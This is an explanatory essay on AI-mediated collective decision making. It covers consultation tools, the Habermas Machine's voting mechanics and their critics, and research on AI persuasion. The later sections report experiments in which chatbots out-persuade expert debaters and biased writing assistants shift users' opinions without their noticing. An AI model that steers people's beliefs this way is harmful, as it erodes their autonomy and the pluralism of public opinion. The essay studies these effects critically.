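# Does AI-mediated collective decision making threaten human control and pluralism?

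## What it means for AI to mediate a collective decision

A collective decision is a choice that binds every member of a group, including those who disagree with it. Parliaments, juries, companies and housing associations all make such decisions. Nearly all of these decisions need some process for turning many people's views into one result. For example, clerks read letters, committees draft motions, and a chair decides when discussion ends. AI mediation is any use of artificial intelligence in that process, from summarising the letters to making the decision.

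The subject has grown quickly since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models (programs that process and produce ordinary prose) available to everyone. People mostly express political opinions in prose, and the British government alone runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Writers on democracy have mostly seen both danger and opportunity in these models. A January 2026 overview from the Carnegie Endowment finds both in elections, citizen deliberation, government services and social cohesion. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) pairs each class of threat with an opportunity, such as taking in the views of very many people in their own words.

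### One decision in five stages

Suppose a city has 200 publicly funded care home places and 320 people who qualify for one, so it must decide who goes first. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London borough of Camden did something close to the first half of such a decision process when it held an AI-assisted conversation with residents about adult social care.

The city starts by asking people for their views. AI can translate, transcribe spoken answers, or help people who write badly to write well. People who rely on it stop finding their own words, and some will stop working out what they think before they answer. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 residents answered one open question, and that 59% of them had never taken part in a council decision before. Participation did widen, but not only because of the software, since the council also bought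 bus-shelter advertisements and offered a £1,000 prize draw. The widening was also uneven, with 67% of participants identifying as women. At the launch, Camden Council (2025) spoke of AI giving thousands of residents the chance to shape decisions, but the number who took part was just over 1,500.

No committee will read thousands of consultation responses, so someone condenses them. With the British government's tool Consult, software proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns every response to one or more themes. People no longer read the responses, so a councillor who sees "near family: 31%" on a dashboard does not learn that one respondent's husband lives in a care home across the city.

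Condensing people's proposals loses information, whether humans or AI do it. Camden's residents proposed 142 actions, which council staff merged into 71. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that voluntary organisations reviewing the findings thought prevention and early support were under-emphasised. The merging may not have contributed to this, because the opening question asked what would matter if someone *needed* care, which steers people away from prevention.

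The next step is writing the options. An AI mediator, a system that takes in several people's views and returns a common text or option, can do this in minutes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example. People then stop bargaining over the wording and lose the chance to learn what the others will not give up. In the invented city, the software returns three schemes for ranking applicants: by medical need, by time waited, or by distance from their families. The list leaves out paying relatives to provide care at home, and a council choosing among three drafts may never notice the omission.

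Camden council mostly kept this work with people, partly because the tools were disappointing. It tried a platform on which small groups talked without a facilitator. Demos, the think tank that led the trial, reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that some groups sat in silence at first and quieter participants said little, although 83–93% of participants across the sessions felt they had been able to share their views. The platform then fitted 71 ideas into ten-minute rounds, and the council judged the resulting ranking too rushed to be much use. It went back to ordinary video calls, where thirty residents spent twelve hours drafting what they expected of the council, the government and each other.

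When the councillors then choose a scheme, AI can forecast what each option would cost or recommend one. It can also act as an AI representative, a system that deliberates or votes on behalf of one person or one kind of person, such as residents with dementia who cannot attend. The risk is that the councillors stop weighing the schemes themselves. Accepting a machine's output without judging it on its merits is deference, and people can defer without noticing.

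Finally, the city enforces its choice. Software scores each applicant and sends the letters. Staff stop looking at individual applicants, and a family that is refused may find nobody who can explain why. Enforcement may also shape later opinion, which would make the process a cycle. After some years of letters about "priority band 3", residents may answer the next consultation in terms of bands, though this is conjecture.

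### Who imposes the answer

A machine's answer can become binding on people when an official or manager adopts it. That person can still refuse it, so the practical question is how often they do and how long they spend reviewing the answer. Most people whom Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked about Consult were comfortable with it because it covers a small part of the process, humans oversee it, and it makes no decisions, and their comfort depended on those limits.

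Alternatively, the output takes effect directly, without a person having to approve it. In Australian home care, the Integrated Assessment Tool uses an assessor's answers about an older person to assign one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that guidance from May 2025 still let assessors adjust the result. Since 1 November 2025, they have been unable to override it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors now was. The minister, Sam Rae, maintains that the algorithm does not replace them, but workers dispute this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026).

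The health department also insists that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI. That may well be true, and if so, the tool is not AI mediation in the strict sense. It is still a good example of direct effect, because it left older Australians with no one at the assessment who could overrule the result, and that loss would be the same if the tool were a neural network.

The two routes are less distinct in practice than in law. An official who approves every recommendation within a few seconds has the formal power to refuse, but the machine's output effectively determines the decision.

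### Control, pluralism and their loss

Human control is the ability of the people bound by a decision to understand it, change it and reverse it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. Understanding a decision means being able to find out what it is based on. Changing it means altering the rule for the next case, and reversing it means undoing what the rule has already done to someone.

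The Australian tool scores differently on each criterion. The government has set out the rules in law, yet frontline workers call the tool a black box. A Senate bill seeks to restore human oversight, so the rule can be changed, though slowly. People who disagree with their classification can request a review, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that these requests have risen nearly sixfold. The increase shows that the burden of getting a decision reversed has shifted to the person assessed. It doesn't show that the tool errs six times as often, because some requests may be for corrections that assessors once made themselves. A reversal can also come too late. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and rising prices, among the features of the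 programme that all too often speed up older people's decline.

Pluralism means that differing values, opinions and independent centres of power persist in one society. Opinions are judgements about what is true or what to do, for instance that moving people far from their families makes them ill. Values are the standards people use to weigh those judgements, for instance whether a long wait should earn someone a place or only need should. Independent centres of power are the councils, courts, unions, newspapers and firms that can act without one another's permission.

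A system can protect one of these while damaging another. The city's platform might display every cluster of opinion, including the smallest, but a later scoring tool might impose a single ordering of values by treating a month of waiting as equal to a fixed amount of medical need for everyone. Fifty cities might lease one tool and each set its own weights. This respects their different values but lets one supplier change the price or withdraw the tool in all fifty. A city that builds its own model doesn't depend on that supplier, but it can still ignore its minorities.

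Even in a careful process, the word "consensus" can hide disagreement. Camden's panel set its own threshold for consensus at 73% agreement, and support for its expectations ranged from 83% to 97%. If all thirty residents voted, 83% support means that about five of them did not agree with what went forward as a consensus.

Three more terms describe ways control or pluralism can fail. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice without their consent and for their own good, as when the city moves a man out of his home because software predicts that he will fall. Belief lock-in occurs when a population settles on a belief and new evidence no longer changes it. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs a society for a very long time and nobody can revise it.

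### Seven threats on a loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, is the most systematic map of how these failures might come about. Borrowing from the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch, it treats governance as a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments, lawsuits and protests (input). Institutions sort these and decide (processing). The institutions then publish rulings and reasons, which people must understand to contest them and take part the next time (feedback). In the care-home case, the residents' answers are the input; the condensing, drafting and choosing are the processing; and the letters are the feedback.

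The draft's central claim is that AI can break the links between these parts even when every output is harmless. Suppose the city checks the identity of everyone who writes in, but most of them use a chatbot. Officials can no longer infer from a long and well-argued letter that the writer cares or knows much, so they will misjudge what the public wants even if no letter is fraudulent. The draft locates seven threats in the loop and considers whether alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, would help with each.

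| Threat | Where it acts | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Public beliefs | Many people rely on similar models, and the range of framings and arguments narrows | A side effect of current methods |
| Belief reinforcement | Public beliefs | Personalised, flattering assistants harden what each user already thinks | A side effect; better training helps in part |
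| Congested bureaucracy | Processing | Cheap, plausible submissions exceed what staff can read | Persists however good the model |
| Epistemic flood | Processing | Producing content costs far less than checking it | Persists; refusals help at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why a system decided as it did | More faithful explanations would help in part |
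| Normative centralization | Authority | Governments buy a model and import its developer's values with it | A result of alignment working as intended |
| Power concentration | The whole loop | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | Persists however good the model |

Belief homogenization affects pluralism of opinions, normative centralization affects pluralism of values, and power concentration affects pluralism of independent centres of power. A remedy for one of these problems may not address the others.

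The draft is theoretical, and the experiments and cases it draws on support it unevenly. Its example of a congested office is Maricopa County, Arizona, where activists flooded election staff with records requests after the 2020 election. They did this without advanced tools, so the mechanism is credible, but the case doesn't show how much AI adds. The draft proposes using simulations to find the volume at which a comment system stops working. It also considers the view that societies will adapt unaided, as they did to the printing press. It responds that AI may compress the time for adjustment from decades to years and weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. This is a reasonable forecast, but nobody has yet observed it happening.

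### Compared with what

These concerns count against AI mediation only if the alternative is better, and decisions made without AI also filter what people say. In a city without AI, an officer skims a sample of the letters, party groups settle which schemes reach a vote, and the local paper picks one family's story. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that bureaucracies, markets, opinion polls and democracy itself all work by reducing people to summaries that leave out most of the detail, because millions of people cannot coordinate otherwise. AI is a new way of making such summaries, and research should examine how it interacts with the old ones. Guzman Piedrahita's group concedes that public channels have long favoured the organised and the rich, and that a human caseworker can act on an unrecorded hunch.

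Their best example of AI mediation working well comes from Taiwan, which in 2024 convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. AI synthesised the proposals the same day, a law followed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The law presumably caused most of the fall, but few parliaments hear from so many ordinary people on a technical bill.

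Tests of Consult show what a fair comparison looks like and how easily one goes wrong. The Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. In 70,738 responses each checked by one reviewer, the reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged 73% of the time. In 17,000 responses each checked by two people, the two gave identical themes 65% of the time. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and surplus themes, Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

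Reviewers seem to agree with the machine more than with each other, but they all saw the machine's themes before judging, and the median check took 19 seconds. A reviewer who clicks straight through is counted as agreeing. A UK government evaluation of a second consultation tool calls this design "non-blind". Seeing the themes first may also have pulled paired reviewers towards each other, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in agreement it explains.

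On a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores from the same exercise show a smaller and more believable lead, with 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against 0.74 between the two groups. For sorting responses into approved themes, Consult is probably about as good as the staff who would otherwise do it, and far cheaper.

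That conclusion covers averages. As the Knight essay explains, statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, and may give no sign that a case is rare. Staff miss things too, but different readers tend to miss different things, whereas one model can repeat the same omission in every office that uses it. The Incubator for AI checked one group, people who reported a disability or health condition, and found no difference in performance. In the care-home city, the people to check would be those with unusual circumstances, such as a couple who will move only together, or a deaf man who needs staff who sign. Errors on their responses would barely change an average over thousands.

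## How an AI mediator turns many opinions into one statement

Consult sorts responses into themes but does not resolve the disagreements between people. An AI mediator tries to resolve some of them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine to do this and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

The Habermas Machine's designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because, as they read him, he held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Its method comes from caucus mediation, a form of human dispute resolution in which the parties never talk to one another. A mediator meets each party privately and then makes a proposal that all of them might accept.

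### From five opinions to one text

Suppose five residents of the city with too few care home places must say how it should rank applicants. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion. In the experiments, these opinions averaged 65 words.

A generative model, which is a language model trained on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, reads all five opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements. A second and much smaller model, the reward model, estimates how much each resident would agree with each candidate. It takes in one resident's opinion and one candidate, and it returns a score. The developers trained it on rankings from earlier participants using the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of connecting scores to choices. If a resident's scores for statements s and t are r(s) and r(t), the probability that the resident prefers s to t is

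e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Sorting the sixteen scores produces a predicted ballot for each resident.

The software counts the five predicted ballots by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. For each pair of candidates, it counts how many ballots rank one above the other. A candidate that beats all the others wins, but sometimes no candidate does. For example, three of seven voters might rank the candidates X, Y, Z, while two rank them Y, Z, X and two rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 5–2, Y beats Z by 5–2, and Z beats X by 4–3. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in it. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 5, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of only 4, so X finishes above Z.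 X also finishes above Y, because its direct win has a strength of 5 and the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of only 4, so X wins.

The method also keeps similar candidate statements from splitting the votes of people who like them. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, because it may word the same compromise in several ways.

Up to this point, no resident has voted on anything. In the experiments, the software ran its simulated election several times and showed participants the winners, which they rated and ranked themselves. Each person then wrote a private critique of the top-ranked statement. The generative model used the critiques, the original opinions and that statement to draft revisions, which the group also ranked. Finally, everyone chose between the original top-ranked statement and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

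The real votes give people some control, since they can turn down a draft that the reward model wrongly predicted they would like. But they cannot vote for a draft that the simulated election eliminated. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a paper by many of the same developers, report that when they removed parts of the system, the simulated election's predicted ballots and counting rule explained more of the high approval than anything else.

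### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The machine's statement against one by a human mediator | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | Positions before and after | Agreement within groups rose by about 8 points |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions written with and without the critiques | Participants ranked the revisions that used critiques higher |
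| Reading only | 372 in 75 groups | Positions before and after rating one another's opinions | No change in agreement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Positions before and after, on nine questions | A similar rise in agreement |

The AI mediator had a modest lead over the human mediators, who were randomly chosen participants rather than professionals. The researchers trained them and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Neither the AI nor the human mediators received a round of critiques in this comparison. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements got better ratings, but people still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

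A separate panel of 155 outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human-written ones. Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that the judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness. But in the detailed results, the judges saw no difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, though they did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. I take this to mean that a language model can write such statements at least as well as a motivated amateur, and in seconds rather than several minutes.

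The developers measured division with an index, the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split 3–2 scores 20, and one split 4–1 scores 60. One person changing sides in a group of five therefore moves the index by 40 points, and an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

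People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views does not explain the effect. The effect may not depend much on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that people converge because they have a good common text to react to. None of these experiments compared the AI mediator with an ordinary conversation, since the people in the reading-only experiment did not talk to one another.

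To find out whose views the statements carried, the researchers used a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each question they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and read off where each opinion and each group statement fell. They then modelled the statement as a weighted average:

group statement = (1 − w) × majority position + w × minority position.

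Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight w in the first statements was 0.29, exactly proportional to their size, and it rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, which is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

This is a good sign for minorities, though the measure is coarse. An opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported on a rating scale. The line also measures only which side a text takes and how firmly, not the reasons it gives. The statement could leave out a resident's point that separating couples makes them ill and still fall at the same place on the line.

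Although minorities gained weight in the text, they lost supporters on balance. The majority grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not shift further towards the majority, so the researchers attribute the movement to what the statements contained. The experiment cannot show whether people changed their minds because they met better arguments or because they gave way to what now looked like the group's view.

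Groups in the virtual assembly tended to move in the same direction without ever meeting. The assembly ran for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies hear. The share of participants who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The AI's statements might have caused these shifts if they leaned towards one side. The researchers tested this and found no significant link between the lean of a group's statements and the direction in which its members moved. This null result is only mildly reassuring, and AI-edited text can also be slanted in its framing, which a scale from "no" to "yes" would miss.

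### How the counting rule and the errors pick the winner

Suppose three drafts remain for the care home question. Statement A would rank applicants by medical need alone. Statement B would rank them by need but reserve some places for people with family nearby. Statement C would put people with family nearby first. Three residents rank A over B over C, and the other two rank C over B over A.

In pairwise voting, A beats both B and C by 3–2, so the Schulze method selects A, although two of the five residents rank it last. Another rule might protect whoever is worst off by choosing the statement whose worst ranking on any ballot is highest. B would win under that rule because everyone ranks it second, while A and C are each somebody's last choice.

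Now suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that one of the three A supporters ranks B first, A second and C third. On the predicted ballots, B beats A by 3–2 and still beats C by 3–2, so B now wins the pairwise vote as well. B may be the kinder outcome, but three of the five residents still prefer A, and they have been overruled by mistake.

The rule that protects the worst-off also has a weakness. If the model wrongly predicts that even one resident ranks B last, each of the three statements will appear to be someone's last choice, and the rule cannot pick a winner.

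| Predicted ballots | Pairwise (Schulze) winner | Winner when protecting the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | A | B |
| One A supporter wrongly predicted to put B first | B | B |
| Any one resident wrongly predicted to put B last | A | Three-way tie |

Choosing a rule therefore means favoring either the majority or the least satisfied members of the group, which is a political decision even when an engineer makes it. Prediction errors can reverse that decision without anyone noticing. An A supporter could also deliberately cause the result in the last row of the table by writing an opinion that makes her sound hostile to B. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the machine treats opinions as sincere, and that people who used it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it.

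The developers have changed the rule. A 2022 predecessor of the machine used predictions of how strongly each person would agree with a statement. Its makers tried a range of formulas for combining these predictions, from a utilitarian one that gave everyone's agreement equal weight to one named after the philosopher John Rawls that counted only the person who agreed least. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues pointed out two problems with such scores. They assume that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and they reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid much of this, but they can't show that a question matters far more to one person than to another. If all ballots are equal, a woman whose husband is on the waiting list counts for as much as a neighbour with no interest in the matter. Spang and Coeckelbergh call for such differences to be counted in the title of their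 paper, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*.

The 2026 paper presents the counting rule as transparent and something a community could adjust, for example to give minorities more weight. I think this is right, and it is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a compromise, where nobody can say what rule produced the answer. But the people bound by the decision gain control only if they can see the rule and have a say in how it is set.

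Prediction errors are harder to deal with because they probably affect some groups more than others. The developers warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and they report that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. Those over 65 have the most at stake in a consultation about care homes. The developers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct any mistakes. The A supporter whose ranking was misread could then have quickly corrected it, but the developers offer this as an idea to explore and report no test of it.

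A counting rule can only select from the statements the generative model wrote. According to the 2026 paper, the developers prevented exact duplicates among the candidates but added no mechanism to make them varied or representative. If all sixteen drafts are based on the assumption that care happens in a care home, the option of paying relatives to provide it cannot be selected in the first round. A resident could still raise that option in a critique, which is a good reason not to drop the critiques to save time.

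The process is harder with larger groups. The experiments used groups of about five, and the developers expect that feeding in thousands of opinions at once might yield short, bland statements. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI mediator would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. Participants could inspect every layer, which they can't do when a model processes a thousand opinions at once.

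But layers can also let a minority view win. If a bare majority decides at each level, a view needs only six of the ten people at a table, six of the ten tables in a cluster and six of the ten clusters, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents could outvote the other 784. This is the worst case, since the machine looks for compromises and does not simply adopt the larger side's text. Still, whoever assigns people to tables has some power over the result.

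### Keeping more than one statement

Some of these difficulties arise only because the group has to end up with a single text. Generative social choice, a framework from Sara Fish and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to produce several statements and guarantees that each sizeable subgroup gets one that represents its views.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people assigned to each. The software judges a statement by the lowest score that its 20 strongest supporters would give it, and looks for the statement for which that score is highest. It assigns that statement to those 20 people, then repeats the search among the remaining 80 until it has five statements. The guarantee is that no group of 20 or more people would all score some other statement at or above a certain level while all scoring their own assigned statements below it.

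In the care home example with two statements, the procedure first finds A for the three residents who want it, then C for the other two. (The guarantee would require 2.5 residents, but only two remain after the first step.) It leaves out B, everyone's second choice. The two statements accurately show the council that the group is divided, but the council still has to decide what to do.

The guarantee is a mathematical result about an ideal model that always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's scores correctly. Real models only approximate this, so they can still misread residents. The number of statements is also a political choice, because it determines how small a group the guarantee can cover. With 100 people, a group of 12 is covered if there are nine statements but not if there are five.

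On Polis, an online platform for large consultations, participants write short statements themselves and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software then places people who vote alike near one another on a map and marks out the clusters. According to Tessler and colleagues, such platforms show where a population agrees and where it divides, and can include more people than discussion groups can.

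Polis can also rank statements by their support across clusters, essentially by multiplying the shares that agree in each cluster. If one cluster has 80 people and another has 20, a statement supported by 90% of the large cluster and 10% of the small one has 74% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both clusters scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ranks higher, though a simple vote count would put it second.

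The developers of the Habermas Machine object that voting on separate statements misses people's reasoning. A resident can agree that families should live close by, but her vote doesn't show why she agrees or what she would give up for it. But every sentence on the map comes from a participant, so no model has reworded anyone's view. Researchers have begun to use language models to summarise Polis conversations, which would mean that a model rewords some of what participants wrote.

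### Agreement without conversation

Much of the criticism of the Habermas Machine comes from deliberative democracy, the theory that collective decisions get their legitimacy from "the quality of the reasoning process" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and not from adding up preferences. By that standard, a statement can fail even if everybody likes it. The 2026 paper discusses only one of the critics below by name, but it is relevant to most of their arguments.

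In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Nicolás Palomo Hernández objects to making agreement the target. He argues that the machine's process cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable, because ending without an agreed text would count as a malfunction. He adds that this target reflects a misreading of Habermas, for whom people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it, and every outcome stays open to challenge. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Alessandro Volpe also questions the nature of the agreement such a machine produces, as well as its moral inclusivity and implicit rationality.

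Tessler and colleagues partly answer these objections. By common ground they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. A statement could record that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y, and so set the agenda for a vote. They also insist that the machine's texts are proposals for people to amend or reject. This answers the charge that its output closes the debate, since nothing in the experiments bound anybody. But the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, so an honest record of disagreement is chosen only if people prefer it to a smooth compromise. I think the objection to that target still applies to the machine they tested, though it need not apply to one trained to describe disputes accurately.

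Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average agreement, but this describes the 2022 predecessor on which he relies. The 2024 machine applies the Schulze method to rankings instead, so his criticism is out of date. The new method is no more neutral, however, as the care home example shows.

A second complaint is that participants don't exchange views with one another. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the result "deliberation without citizens", in which people write opinions and rank texts, and software does the rest. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the experiments never measured whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He suspects that people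 learn what others value through the friction that the machine removes.

In their 2026 paper, the developers concede that digital caucus mediation largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that without reciprocal trust a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice. In its favour, they argue that privacy frees people from social pressure, and that reaching far more people benefits those who would otherwise be left out. Participants in the 2024 experiments mostly felt that they had influenced the result, and almost never felt unwanted pressure. The developers also cite a Stanford platform on which people rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. But people on that platform talk to each other by video while the software manages the discussion, so these ratings are evidence for a different design.

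This objection still stands, and the lack of a comparison with real conversation is the biggest gap in the evidence. Conversation is not a sure remedy, as the silences in some of Camden's online groups showed. A city could also use both, by having the machine draft a text for people to debate in person. The developers also suggest that human facilitators could edit the machine's drafts.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people will presume the mediator is objective. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, which the research group MINT summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. In the care home example, a resident who believes that the software has found the group's common ground might not know that the result would have been different under another rule.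 Sætra fears that people who think a text is neutral will examine it less closely. In the experiments, participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

The 2026 paper deals mainly with the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is better than a human's. It proposes giving clear explanations, presenting evidence of effectiveness, and emphasizing how well the design fits democratic principles. These measures raise trust, so they do little to help people who already trust the machine too much. Letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings would help with both problems, because it would show them that the rankings are guesses. The obvious experiment is to show people the same statement, attributed to either a human or a machine, and compare the ratings. The developers report no such experiment, so the objection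 remains open and the preference for the machine's statements is a little harder to interpret.

The choice of discussion questions is a smaller concern. A language model wrote them from 175 examples by the developers, who then removed any likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández thinks this narrows what people may debate, but he grants that a group could bring its own questions. The filtering limits what the experiments can tell us about the most bitter disputes, but it is not an objection to the tool itself.

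Ownership is a more serious concern. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that deliberative products let large technology firms appear public-spirited while they entrench themselves in another part of society, and that consulting people as isolated individuals sidelines parties, unions and social movements. The 2026 paper leaves open who should train and run such a system. DeepMind has published its questions and training data, and the developers note that one could build a similar machine from ordinary chatbots, so a city would not have to depend on Google. But the city would still consult its residents one at a time, and a care workers' union or a patients' association could take part only by submitting a paragraph of opinion, as each resident does.

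## How AI shifts what individuals and groups believe

An AI mediator works from the opinions people type into it. By the time a resident of the care-home city submits hers, she may have discussed the question with a chatbot, asked an assistant to improve her draft and read neighbours' posts polished by software. Any of these can change what she believes, or what other people think she believes, before the council sees her answer.

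### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions, spent a median of 14 minutes chatting with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against this group.

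| Persuader | Shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves. They had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These sessions narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it. No individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

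The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it said more. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was held to roughly that length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A correlation between thirteen averages is weak evidence of a cause, but the result with the restricted AI also suggests that making more claims increased persuasion.

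Experiments from 2025 fit this account. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Hackenburg's group found the factual richness of a chatbot's answers mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or model size. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of 1.9 points is large for a 15-minute typed conversation, but it would decide only a close vote. The follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan. It also can't show how quickly the effect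 faded, so it is a poor guide to a campaign that reaches people in the last week before a referendum.

A separate experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the share that went to Save the Children by 21 percentage points, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

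Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. They point out that across digital media, the number of people a message reaches tends to matter more than how persuasive it is. They also instructed their chatbots to persuade, but a resident who asks a chatbot about care homes usually wants information or help with a letter.

### What writing assistants do

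*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that he had biased for or against social media. Their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people who wrote alone, and more of them reported sharing its view.

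A later study in *Science Advances* tested the same effect on political questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, about 2,500 people took part, and those who saw biased suggestions moved roughly half a point towards the AI's view on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they did not accept the text. If that figure is right, the shift is about an eighth of the scale, close to what the persuasive chatbots achieved by arguing. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote made no difference.

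Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offers an explanation of why people miss AI's influence on their views. Bhat interviewed 19 people who had written with AI and traced the ideas in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced thinking up ideas and putting them into words. Writers felt in full control because they could always edit the final text, but they were choosing among ideas the AI had suggested.

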